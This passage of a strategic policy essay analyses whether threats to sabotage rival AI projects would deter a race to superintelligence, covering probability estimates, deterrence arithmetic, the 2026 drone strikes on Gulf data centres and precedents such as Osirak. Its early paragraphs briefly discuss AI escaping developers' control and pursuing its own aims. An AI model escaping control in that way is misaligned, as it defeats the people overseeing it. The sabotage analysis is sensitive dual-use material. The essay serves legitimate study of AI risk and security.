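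Resilience gives much less protection against an AI that escapes control. Suppose a rival counts domination and loss of control as equal losses of 100 each. If resilience halves the harm from domination but does nothing about loss of control, a rival that is 90% confident that the leader will keep control expects a loss of 55 instead of 100. A rival that is only 50% confident expects a loss of 75, and still has a strong reason to attack. MIRI's researchers, who think loss of control is far more likely than that, would expect resilience to reduce the loss very little.

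Mazarr counts work on alignment and control as part of resilience, and wants better warning when a model begins to escape its developers. But *Rideout* does not try to restrict the pace of AI, and a promise never to attack would protect reckless projects as well as careful ones. Governments could make an exception for a developer that was losing control, but they would have to judge this from outside, perhaps very quickly, and the developer's government might see the exception as an excuse for sabotage.

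## Would states carry out the threat, and would it deter?

The arguments for and against threatening sabotage both depend on what governments would do in a crisis none of them has faced. In December 2025, Delaney estimated a chance of about 25% that China would attack for fear of losing nearly all its power and that the United States would then back down. The estimate multiplies a 70% chance that China would have this fear, a 60% chance that it would then attack, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down.

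His numbers depend on how he defines the outcomes. He counts China as having lost nearly all its power if the Communist Party has fallen or the country is no longer a great power. He counts an attack only if it delays American AI by at least six months, so an ineffective hacking campaign would not qualify. Six months is close to the lead that American companies have in released models.

The six-month test is part of the second step, so Delaney's figures imply a 42% chance of such a delay (0.7 × 0.6), whatever Washington does afterwards. The 25% is the chance that the delay occurs and the United States also gives way. Delaney presents it as the chance of the delay alone, so he seems to understate the disruption his numbers imply.

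The test also leaves out the outcome MAIM's supporters most want, which is that Washington never races because it expects an attack. The threat would then have worked, but there would be no attack or delay to measure. Delaney recognises that a government that expected China to attack, and expected to give in, might do best not to race, or at least not to race visibly.

He treats the steps as "largely independent", but strictly the multiplication doesn't need independence. It needs each figure to assume that the earlier steps have happened, which is how he words them, but it is hard to judge a probability that way. Suppose Washington would back down in 60% of cases, and Chinese intelligence can partly tell in advance. China attacks 80% of the time when Washington would yield and 30% of the time when it would fight. The overall chance of an attack is then

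$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.6,$$

which matches Delaney's second figure. But in four out of five of those attacks the United States yields, so the third figure should be 80% and the total about 34%.

The more decisive superintelligence looks, the more China has to fear, but the United States also has more to gain by pressing on. Evidence that makes China more likely to carry out the threat may therefore make the United States harder to deter.

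### Whether China would expect to lose its power

According to Delaney, a first-mover advantage in superintelligence is decisive only if the gap in ability between American and Chinese systems becomes large and stays large. China would not lose its power just because the United States reached superintelligence a week earlier. He adds that if AI advances very fast, China may not notice the danger in time, and if it advances slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. A transition lasting months to years would give China both a reason to attack and time to do it.

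China's nuclear weapons are the best reason to doubt that it would lose everything. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, doubts whether AGI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, and the same doubts extend to superintelligence. A disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once. Nobody could rehearse it at full scale, so even a very capable AI would struggle to estimate the chance of success. Some things would also remain unpredictable, such as which plan a general chooses by tossing a coin in private.

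Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually won. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear damage, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion.

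But North Korea is not a great power, and China's fall to a similar position would meet Delaney's definition of near-total loss of power. If Fearon is right, conquest is unlikely, but China could still lose most of its influence abroad. He accepts that AGI could help a state take territory that its opponent does not consider vital. He takes no position on AI systems that pursue their own aims, against which nuclear deterrence offers no obvious protection.

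China might also avoid falling far behind. Wildeford and Delaney argued in 2025 that AI had been advancing at a "digestible pace", with China about six months behind, and that China could very likely steal a model's weights if it wanted to. If the Chinese government was confident it could catch up, it would have little reason to risk an attack. A defender of MAIM agreed in a reply to their essay that a small, stable gap gives neither side much reason for sabotage, but warned that this would change if progress accelerated.

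For example, suppose the leader is seven months ahead when its research alone becomes ten times faster. Seven months later, it has done work that would have taken nearly six years at the old pace, while its rival has only reached the leader's starting point. Stolen weights would also go out of date sooner. A three-week delay hardly matters today, but it would then put a stolen copy behind by about seven months of work at the old pace. And if the leader had sixteen times the thief's computing power, as the Institute for Progress estimates for the top American laboratories, the thief could run only a sixteenth as many copies of the same model.

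### How much AI speeds up AI research

The size of the first-mover advantage therefore depends on how much AI accelerates its own development. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish a fully autonomous intelligence recursion from the AI-assisted research that was already under way when they wrote in September 2025. The difference is important because the work that people still do limits the speed of the whole. If AI does a share $f$ of the work $k$ times faster, research as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

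$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

If AI did 80% of the work ten times faster, research would be about 3.6 times faster. If AI did that 80% instantly, research would still be only five times faster. A tenfold gain would require AI to do more than 90% of the work. The share of a laboratory's code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of the speed-up. Researchers may still have to choose experiments and wait for chips to run them.

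If AI were already multiplying the leaders' advantage, Chinese models should be falling further behind American ones. CAISI's test in April 2026 found a gap of about eight months, at most slightly wider than the average of seven months since 2023, though the two figures come from different measures. This evidence is indirect, because a constant gap in months becomes a growing gap in ability if the whole field speeds up, and tests of released models reveal little about the systems that laboratories use internally.

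Some forecasters expected faster change, including Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy work at OpenAI. He predicted in Kreps and colleagues that by 2027 AI would be able to do most economically valuable tasks done on computers. That would include much of AI research, though the formula shows that the remaining tasks could still slow that research.

Chinese leaders will act on their beliefs about AI, even if those beliefs are wrong. Delaney chose 70% because he expects them to become more aware of AI's importance, although he thinks they may still find talk of decisive advantages too speculative. He notes that doubts about whether today's language models will lead to superintelligence are more common among influential people in China than in the United States. If the doubters are wrong, an American breakthrough could surprise China while it is working on other methods.

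One of Delaney's readers was less sceptical than he was and thought it 90% likely that China would worry enough to sabotage American AI, since models that can hack or help make biological weapons would force the government to pay attention. This reader thought China would not need to expect domination, because wanting to keep up would be reason enough. Another reader was much more sceptical than Delaney, and thought that senior party officials would find the threat outlandish and that Chinese technology executives could always assure them the country was only a little behind.

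These readers may both be right, but about different kinds of attack. Wanting to keep up with a rival is enough to justify spying and hacking, which states already do, but a government would probably need to expect disaster before it fired missiles.

### The commitment problem

War is costly for both sides, so two governments that understand each other should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explained why they may still fail. A rising state can offer generous terms today, but once it is stronger it can demand more for itself, and nobody can hold it to its word. Its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can lead to preventive war even if neither side hates the other or misjudges its strength.

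The numbers show why generosity may not help. Suppose the United States and China compete for influence worth 1 unit a year, each has half of it, and both look twenty years ahead. If the United States reaches superintelligence within a year, China will have nothing from then on. The most that Washington can hand over beforehand is one year of all the influence, worth 1. Sabotage that succeeds would let China keep its half for twenty years, worth 10, while sabotage that fails would leave it with nothing. If the chance of success is $s$ and the attack costs $A$, China does better to attack when

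$$10s - A > 1.$$

If an attack had a 50% chance of success, China would attack unless its losses from doing so exceeded 4 units, or four years of everything the two countries compete for. A promise to share influence after superintelligence would be worth much more to China than any payment beforehand, but Washington cannot make that promise binding.

AI differs from the usual sources of a shift in power, such as a growing economy or population, because a government can choose not to begin an intelligence recursion. Washington could therefore prevent the shift instead of promising to behave well after it. China would still need to check that Washington was holding back, but inspecting data centres is easier than verifying a promise about the distant future.

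The United States might also decide that dominating China was not worth the trouble. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let a country get its way, from an "overwhelming" one, which would let it do so while giving up or risking almost nothing. With only a decisive advantage, a campaign against China would divert resources from a booming American economy and lose the gains from trade. It would also endanger American cities if some Chinese warheads survived. This gives China a reason for confidence that does not depend on American goodwill, though that reason would be weaker if Washington expected China to catch up later.

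Mueller points out in Kreps and colleagues that a state that already had AGI might also use preventive attacks to keep its advantage. This possibility would give lagging states another reason to act early.

Great powers facing this kind of threat have sometimes started preventive wars, as Mazarr observes, but they have also declined to. In the late 1940s the United States alone had nuclear weapons and could expect the Soviet Union to acquire them, yet it did not attack. One of Delaney's readers recalled that the mathematician John von Neumann favoured striking first, but thought the idea was too extreme for the government to consider. The commitment problem can explain why a government is tempted to attack, but it is not enough to predict that the government will do so.

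### Whether China would attack and the United States would yield

Delaney puts the second step at 60% because, although he finds the strategic case for sabotage strong, he thinks a government might find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to begin. His list of possible attacks ranges from hacking to the use of nuclear weapons, and he expects the more severe ones to be much less likely. An attack on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

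The reader who gave 90% for the first step put the chance of low-level sabotage at about 95%, of direct strikes at about 20%, and of the United States backing down at 70%. Multiplying the figures for each kind of attack gives about 60% for a hacking campaign and 13% for direct strikes. The 60% is not comparable with Delaney's 25%, because the reader doubted that hacking alone would slow American AI much. Even so, the estimates show how much the answer depends on what counts as carrying out the threat.

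In one respect, a threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation. Mueller notes that a threat is more credible when carrying it out would serve the state's interests. A country that has already suffered a nuclear attack gains little by destroying its enemy's cities, but a state that expects ruin from a rival's AI project has an interest in stopping it. The risk of nuclear war could still outweigh that interest.

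On the third step, Delaney expects American voters to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. If both countries survived as great powers, the United States would keep most of what it wanted. An administration could also present a slowdown as its own decision, made for safety. But politicians might see any concession as weakness, and officials might think China was bluffing, since it did not act on many of its past "final warnings".

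Delaney's more confident reader thought that sabotage could prevent a larger war, because Washington could respond to hacking with more hacking. But a government with an easy way to hit back has less need to settle. The reader expected a few years of persistent, low-level sabotage while both countries kept making progress in AI. In that case, states would carry out the threat without deterring anybody.

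### Whether sabotage costs more than stopping

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a leader may as well race, because halting involves "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack".

The RAND objection applies even if sabotage would probably succeed, but Abecassis's argument that a mere delay would not deter a bid for dominance depends on sabotage working badly.

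An invented example shows how strong the RAND objection is. Suppose superintelligence is worth 1,000 to a state, the programme costs 100, and stopping is worth 0. Sabotage succeeds with probability $s$, and if it succeeds, the state gets nothing for its money. Racing pays when

$$1000(1-s) - 100 > 0,$$

so sabotage must succeed at least 90% of the time to deter it. Now suppose that a state whose programme is sabotaged also suffers a further penalty of 400. Racing then pays only when

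$$1000(1-s) - 100 - 400s > 0,$$

and the threshold falls to about 64%. For a prize $V$, a cost $C$ and a penalty $H$, the threshold is

$$s^* = \frac{V-C}{V+H}.$$

If the prize were 10,000 and the other figures stayed the same, the threshold would be 99% without the penalty and 95% with it. A penalty that deters a state from seeking a moderate advantage may therefore do almost nothing to deter a bid for dominance.

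The threat also weakens as the project goes on. Once the state has spent the 100, it gains by continuing unless sabotage is certain, or at least 71% likely if there is a penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest tying threats to an intelligence recursion, which would come near the end, when the leader had already paid for most of the chips.

However, a state that decided against an intelligence recursion could keep its data centres and go on selling the services of its existing models. It might lose both to sabotage. That extra loss would act like the penalty in the example, even if the attacker threatened nothing outside the AI industry. To that extent, the RAND researchers overstate the similarity between stopping and being stopped. But the more ordinary business an attack would destroy, the more reason the victim would have to retaliate.

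Stopping might also bring benefits. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that countries that cooperated on AI would still enjoy rapid economic growth, scientific progress and cures for diseases. They would give up the hope of dominating others but be in much less danger of being dominated. If stopping were worth 300 instead of 0, the threshold in the example would be 60% without any penalty, so an offer worth 300 would deter slightly better than a penalty of 400. Combining the two would lower the threshold to about 43%.

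Those benefits depend on the rival holding back as well. Suppose the rival would race regardless, and the state would lose 500 if the rival won, whether the state had stopped voluntarily or because of sabotage. With the penalty of 400, the threshold would rise from 64% to about 74%. A government therefore weakens its threat of sabotage if it continues its own bid for superintelligence.

In a mathematical model of the AI race published by RAND, each state decides whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks. Threats and offers can change a state's choice in such a model only if its leaders believe them.

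Abecassis's argument also changes the example. If successful sabotage only delayed the project, and the delayed result were still worth 600, racing would bring a profit of 500 even if sabotage were certain to succeed. With a penalty of 400 it would still bring 100, so no success rate would deter the state. But he may underestimate the harm a delay would do. If most of the value comes from being first, a six-month delay could remove most of it when the leader is only six to nine months ahead. A delay would matter much less to a leader that was years ahead or wanted superintelligence mainly for economic growth.

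A government may also never make this calculation. Abecassis points out that private companies are driving AI development, so a government can stay in the race by leaving them alone. Officials who fear losing may be reluctant to intervene, even if they would never have approved such a project. To deter the United States, China would have to persuade Washington to restrain companies that may expect to profit from continuing.

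### Steering a racer towards safer methods

The same kind of example can test the reply from Hendrycks and Khoja that threats could still steer a racer towards safer methods.

Suppose a recursion would be worth 1,000 and a slower method, with people directing more of the research, would be worth 500. Each costs 100. Without threats, the recursion brings a profit of 900 and the slower method 400, so the state chooses the recursion. Now suppose rivals would stop a recursion 80% of the time but the slower method only 20% of the time, with a penalty of 400 in either case. The expected profits become

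$$0.2 \times 1000 - 100 - 0.8 \times 400 = -220$$

for the recursion and

$$0.8 \times 500 - 100 - 0.2 \times 400 = 220$$

for the slower method. The state still pursues advanced AI, but more slowly and with more human oversight.

The threat has this effect only if rivals treat the two methods differently. If they were as likely to stop the slower method as the recursion, the slower method's expected result would be −320, compared with −220 for the recursion, so a state determined to race would choose the recursion. Rivals therefore have to tell cautious projects from reckless ones and leave the cautious ones mostly alone, and the leader has to trust them to do so.

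The leader could also try to hide the recursion instead of giving it up. If hiding it reduced the chance of sabotage from 80% to 40%, the leader's expected profit would be 340 before the cost of concealment. The slower method would be the better choice only if concealment cost more than 120. If protection is cheaper than Hendrycks and Khoja expect, the threat would encourage the leader to hide the recursion instead of switching to the slower, safer method.

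## Could sabotage stop an AI programme, and for how long?

An attack would delay an AI project, and the length of the delay would depend on what the attack destroyed. Developers can restart a spoiled training run within days, but they would need months or years to replace chips and buildings. They would probably still know how to build the system, so a government that wanted to continue could begin again.

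### Interrupting a training run

If an attack visibly shuts down a data centre, the developers lose the work done since they last saved a copy of the model and the time they need for repairs. Covert sabotage could set them back further, because they would have to go back to a copy they knew was sound. For example, if somebody sabotages a 90-day training run on day 30, the developers lose two days' work if they notice two days later, but 60 days' work if they notice only at the end.

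Even repeating a whole training run would take only another 90 days. China would have to ruin two or three long runs in a row to close the gap with American models, and the developers would look harder for sabotage after each failure.

A short delay might matter more during an intelligence recursion. A defender of MAIM, replying to the essay by Wildeford and Delaney, expects a recursion to take months and thinks rivals could detect and disrupt it in that time. A rival could use each interruption to negotiate or prepare another attack. But developers who still had their chips and a sound copy of the model could resume, so the rival would have to keep attacking until they agreed to stop.

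### Destroying computing capacity

The argument that AI projects are easy to sabotage is based largely on their physical equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that few companies can make the chips that leading models need, and that most AI computing takes place in large data centres. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Hendrycks and colleagues also think spies could get into most AI companies with little effort.

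How far a loss of chips would set a programme back depends on how fast the programme was growing. Suppose it multiplies its computing capacity by $g$ each year, and an attack destroys a share $x$ of that capacity. If growth then continues at the same rate, the programme returns to its earlier level after

$$t = \frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-x}}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

A programme that doubles its capacity every year would take five months to recover from losing a quarter of that capacity, a year to recover from losing half, and a little over three years to recover from losing 90%. To keep the programme from growing at all, a rival would have to destroy half its capacity every year.

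Better methods would shorten the recovery. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that they are worth a threefold increase in computing power each year. If capacity also doubled every year, the combined effect would be a sixfold annual increase, and the programme would make up for the loss of half its chips in under five months. This timeline is optimistic, because researchers need chips to find and test better methods.

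These calculations concern a whole programme's chips. A rival that attacked one dangerous project would destroy a much smaller share of the country's chips, and Wildeford and Delaney argue that developers could shift training to other facilities while they rebuilt. The RAND researchers' point about hundreds of sites matters more in this case, because the government could take over other sites for the project.

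A company could also replace destroyed training chips with chips it uses to serve customers. Suppose it uses half its chips for each purpose, and an attack destroys the training half. It could still train at full speed by moving all the remaining chips to training, but it would then have none left to serve customers. If it moved only half of them, it would train at half speed and keep half its business. A government that thought the project vital could pay the company for the lost revenue.

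China would find it harder than the United States to replace lost chips. On Epoch AI's estimates, 50,000 H100-equivalents are about 4% of the capacity of Colossus 2 but more than 60% of the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. An American developer could order replacements from Nvidia, though it might have to wait for them. Export controls and the shortage of memory would probably keep a Chinese developer waiting much longer. This is a problem for MAIM because China, as the country that is behind, has more reason to threaten sabotage, but the American programme could recover from it faster.

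An attack on the chip factories would do longer-lasting damage, since they take years to build. But losing Taiwan's factories would harm every country that buys from them, including many that had nothing to do with the targeted project, so an attacker could hardly present such an attack as a limited action against one data centre.

### What happened to the Gulf data centres

Iran's attacks in 2026 give some evidence of how long a bombed data centre stays out of use. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, Iranian drones directly hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm.

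Accounts differ on what damaged the third site, in Bahrain. AWS blamed a nearby drone strike, whereas Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, blame debris from a drone that had been shot down. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). The outages interrupted some banking services.

AWS became more pessimistic about recovery as the months passed. On 2 March it expected recovery "to be prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). It later indicated on its status page that repairs would take months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. Further drone attacks disrupted the Bahrain service on 24 March, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after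 drone attacks* (2026). In April, damage to a second group of data centres made the whole Bahrain service unavailable.

On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain service or to one of its three zones in the Emirates. The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that the company had exhausted every option for recovering data that customers had not moved out of Bahrain in time. Data stored only in the lost Emirati zone cannot be recovered either. AWS was still replacing equipment in the Emirates and promised further news about Bahrain in early 2027.

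Iran carried out only some of its threats. In late March the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, published a list of 18 companies they might target. According to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, the Guards said they had attacked an AWS building in Bahrain days after Iran warned that it could target American companies. In an April video, Iran's armed forces also threatened the Stargate site in the Emirates, but Iran did not act on that threat.

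The attacks also did not stop companies from building. In late October, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that work had generally continued on large AI projects in the Gulf worth more than $100 billion. Insurance had become much more expensive, supply shortages had caused some delays, and Iran had renewed its threats. One consultant who had ranked the Middle East among the strongest data centre markets at the start of the year now preferred to "wait and see".

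The attacks show that drones can put a large data centre out of use for more than six months. But Delaney's six-month test applies to American AI as a whole, and losing a few sites in the Gulf did not delay it by anywhere near that long. A rival could therefore be confident of disabling a data centre but much less confident of stopping a programme, and the deterrence calculations depend on its chance of stopping the programme.

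These attacks are weak evidence of how quickly a developer could resume an interrupted training run, because they were acts of war and the reported losses were of stored data and everyday cloud services. The threat of more drones also slows repairs, and AWS could serve its customers from other countries in the meantime. A government that thought its survival depended on one project would probably rebuild faster, but it might have to find a very large number of scarce AI chips.

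The damage in Bahrain also shows that spare capacity protects less well against deliberate attacks than against unrelated faults. AWS divides each region into zones, separate clusters of one or more data centres, so that a fault in one leaves the others working. If two zones each had a 1% chance of failing in a given week, and the failures were unrelated, both would fail in the same week only once in 10,000 weeks on average. An attack makes a joint failure more likely, because an enemy that has hit one site may deliberately hit its backup. AWS acknowledged that the damage exceeded what its arrangements were designed to withstand.

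Distance and warning protected customers better. After the damage in March, AWS advised them to move their work out of Bahrain, and most did so before the second zone failed in April. An AI developer with similar warning could copy its model weights and move its training to another part of the country. This is a problem for MAIM's escalation ladder, because a state that began with mild attacks, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, would give its rival time to prepare for severe ones.

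### Spreading the work and keeping the knowledge

Moving a project is easier if it does not need another site as large as the one it lost. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results continually, so developers prefer to keep them close together. In distributed training, several sites share the work and exchange results over long distances. If an attack destroyed one of five equal sites, the remaining work would take 25% longer, whereas an attack on a single site holding all the chips might stop the run altogether.

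However, chips at distant sites wait longer for one another's results, unless developers find methods that need fewer exchanges. A fault at one site can also hold up the others if the system cannot run without that site.

Wildeford and Delaney think that developers need central facilities less and less, but they give no measurements of how well distributed training works for the largest models. MIRI's draft treaty would ban research on distributed training, which suggests that MIRI takes the possibility seriously but is not evidence that the research will succeed. Companies are still building enormous single sites, which suggests that they still see a large benefit in concentrating their computing power.

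A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, argues that states could severely disrupt all current large-scale projects as they approached superintelligence. He accepts that this may change if developers need fewer chips or can spread them more widely. States that valued the standoff could then agree to keep their computing centralised. Under such an agreement, the leading state would have to keep its project easier to attack even after it had found a safer arrangement.

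Knowledge is harder to destroy than a training run or a data centre. Copies of a finished model would probably survive, and a developer that had not finished could start again from an earlier model. It might also use weights that another company had published or that its government had stolen. Those weights would probably be less advanced, but the developer would not have to start from nothing.

The researchers would also remember which methods had worked. Much of the effort in developing a new system goes into experiments that fail, and a team that was rebuilding would not have to repeat them. Clancy and Naugle note that training a new skilled workforce is slow and expensive. A rival could hire some of a project's best people, but the colleagues who stayed would still know how to do the work.

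An attack could set back a rival's AI knowledge only if it scattered most of the researchers who had it, and even then they could publish what they knew or train others. A state that wanted a lasting effect would more plausibly keep its rival short of chips, so that the researchers could not use their knowledge. That would require repeated attacks or continuing control over the chip supply.

### The cost of putting a data centre out of reach

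Hendrycks and colleagues think it would be impractical for a government to protect its data centres so well that rivals could not destroy them. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the project's total cost would rise to several hundred billion dollars, some of it taken from the budget for chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would also be much harder than cooling the smaller installations that engineers have put there before. Hackers and disloyal insiders would remain a danger, and rivals could sabotage the site during the years of construction.

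Time is probably a bigger obstacle to building data centres underground than money. Amazon alone has committed 220 billion dollars to expanding its infrastructure in 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*), and a rich government that feared for its survival could spend several times as much over a few years. But if an ordinary data centre takes 18 months to build, an underground one would take four and a half to seven and a half years.

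A bunker dug for today's largest AI project could be far too small for a leading model before it was finished. At the pace Epoch AI has measured since August 2024, the record for a single site grows tenfold in just under two years. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that increasing the number of chips in a finished bunker tenfold would be prohibitively difficult. Building underground would make more sense if growth slowed, or if better methods let developers train leading models with fewer chips.

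The Emirates are considering a mix of less drastic measures. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that officials had planned a five-gigawatt AI campus on a single site of about 26 square kilometres, but now expect to spread most of it across the country and may put some facilities underground. The most sensitive data, such as the armed forces', might go inside mountains. The plans also include air defences, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling.

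Construction of the first phase is continuing, with some changes to protect it from air attack, and its first 200 megawatts were due to come into service in 2026. G42, the Emirati company that leads the project, says work is going as planned. The newspaper's sources did not say what the changes would cost or how long they would delay the project, so the plans cannot yet be used to test the estimate by Hendrycks and colleagues.

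These measures are a response to the threat from Iran. They would give less protection against a great power with better missiles, though an attacker would still have to hit more places. A network of dispersed data centres can easily serve government offices and businesses, which is one of the purposes of the Emirati project, but it may be much less suitable for a single enormous training run.

### A model of two states building and degrading

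Clancy, of the University of Maryland, and Naugle, of Sandia National Laboratories, have tried to model this kind of contest. In their model, each of two states builds up its own AI resources and tries to degrade the other's. The model groups server cabinets into data centres, then adds up the data centres to get each state's total computing power.

In the model, growth creates a shortage of some resource, the state invests in more of it, and the new supply arrives after a delay. The delays differ between resources, so a state may have plenty of one while it waits for another. For example, a state with enough chips for 100 units of computing but buildings for only 80 can use 80. If it lost 15 units' worth of chips, it could still use 80. If it lost 15 units' worth of buildings, it could use only 65, and its spare chips would not help until it built more space for them.

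The victim of an attack recovers its full output only when it has replaced whatever takes longest to replace, so the amount of equipment destroyed is a poor guide to the harm done.

A state can also borrow computing power from abroad. Clancy and Naugle measure AI sovereignty partly as the share of a state's computing power that comes from its own sources. Suppose that 80 of a state's 100 units are its own, an attack destroys 40 of those 80, and allies lend it another 20. The state would then have 80 units, but its own share would have fallen from 80% to 50%. It would have replaced half of what it lost but become more dependent on its allies, who might attach conditions.

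One proposed measure of national power in AI combines computing capacity with the number of leading models a state has, counted for the newest generation, the last three generations and all generations together. It is based on a comparison with air power, which depends on a country's experience of designing aircraft as well as on how many it can fly. An attack on data centres would immediately reduce a state's computing capacity. The state would keep its existing models if copies survived, but it would produce fewer models of the newest generation if it remained short of computing capacity.

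The model also allows for an arms race, in which a state that feels threatened puts more of its workforce, electricity and other resources into AI. The victim of sabotage might do the same and rebuild on a larger scale than it had planned. Clancy and Naugle cannot estimate whether the extra investment would outweigh the damage, because their model is qualitative. They also leave out improvements in training methods, which would help the victim recover, and attacks on training data and chip supplies, which would hinder it. They plan a quantitative version, but it will need realistic figures for how long each resource takes to replace.

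## What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved and how the law judged them

Supporters and critics of threatened sabotage both cite past action against nuclear programmes. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran, Yudkowsky cites Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet.

An attack destroys work, but it may also make the government try harder. Suppose a programme has $W$ years of work left at its present effort. An attack destroys $L$ years' worth of work, and the government then multiplies its effort by $k$. The programme will now take $(W+L)/k$ years instead of $W$, so the attack delays it only if

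$$L > (k-1)W.$$

If a programme had ten years of work left and an attack destroyed another five years' worth, it would have fifteen years of work to do. If the government then doubled its effort, the programme would finish in seven and a half years, sooner than without the attack. Most disputes about the precedents are about how much work the attack destroyed ($L$) or how much the government increased its effort in response ($k$).

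### China in the early 1960s

The Kennedy administration expected China to build a nuclear bomb and considered stopping it. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, reconstructs the debate from declassified papers. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested. American officials also considered air strikes and sabotage teams.

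Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1964 against attacking China's nuclear programme. He thought that a few Chinese bombs would barely change the balance of power, that an attack would only buy time, and that the United States might not know about every site. He was right to doubt the intelligence, because American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium.

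In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than attack the country unprovoked. China tested one the following month, and less than eight years later Richard Nixon visited Beijing.

China's nuclear programme was neither damaged nor delayed, and the United States learned to live with a nuclear-armed China. This is encouraging for advocates of restraint, but the decision not to attack rested partly on a judgement that the stakes were limited. Officials who thought a rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage would not share that judgement.

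### Osirak, 1981

France agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq a research reactor, and Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic bomb. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Israeli agents damaged the reactor's cores with explosives in France in 1979 and may have murdered three engineers working for the programme. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in under two minutes, before it had begun to operate.

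Israel wanted to keep Iraq from making plutonium for a bomb, so the length of the delay depends on how much plutonium the reactor could have made. The CIA estimated about 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even the most sophisticated bomb would have needed about 5 kilograms. If nobody had noticed, Iraq would have needed seven or eight months to make that much on the Israeli estimate and five years on the CIA's.

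Reiter thinks somebody would have noticed if Iraq had used the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. French technicians worked there all the time, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited regularly. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. France also supplied the fuel and could have stopped doing so.

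Saddam responded by releasing a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and telling him to build a bomb in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their buildings.

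Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best, argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead, which proved much harder. Reiter replies that Iraqi scientists had not worked out how to build a usable weapon by 1991, so they would have had no bomb even with plenty of plutonium. He also thinks the enrichment work was going better than Tamsett allows. Jafar expected to have 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, by 1993 or 1994.

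Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". By her account, Iraq was close to having a bomb ten years later. Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike* (2011) quotes her as saying that once Iraq's work went underground, other countries could no longer monitor it or influence Saddam's decisions.

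Reiter says that Saddam had already ordered his scientists in 1979 to build a weapon, in which case the raid would have sped up the weapons programme rather than caused it. But he takes this from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom a former weapons inspector accused of exaggerating. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the American investigation after the 2003 invasion, which also concluded that the raid, and Iraq's failure to replace the reactor, pushed Iraq towards secret enrichment.

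In terms of the formula, Tamsett thinks $L$ was large, while Reiter thinks it was small and $k$ was high. The number of scientists grew more than seventeenfold, though this does not necessarily mean the work went seventeen times faster. The evidence favours the sceptics, because the reactor was a poor source of plutonium and the secret programme came close to succeeding. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

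### Syria and Stuxnet

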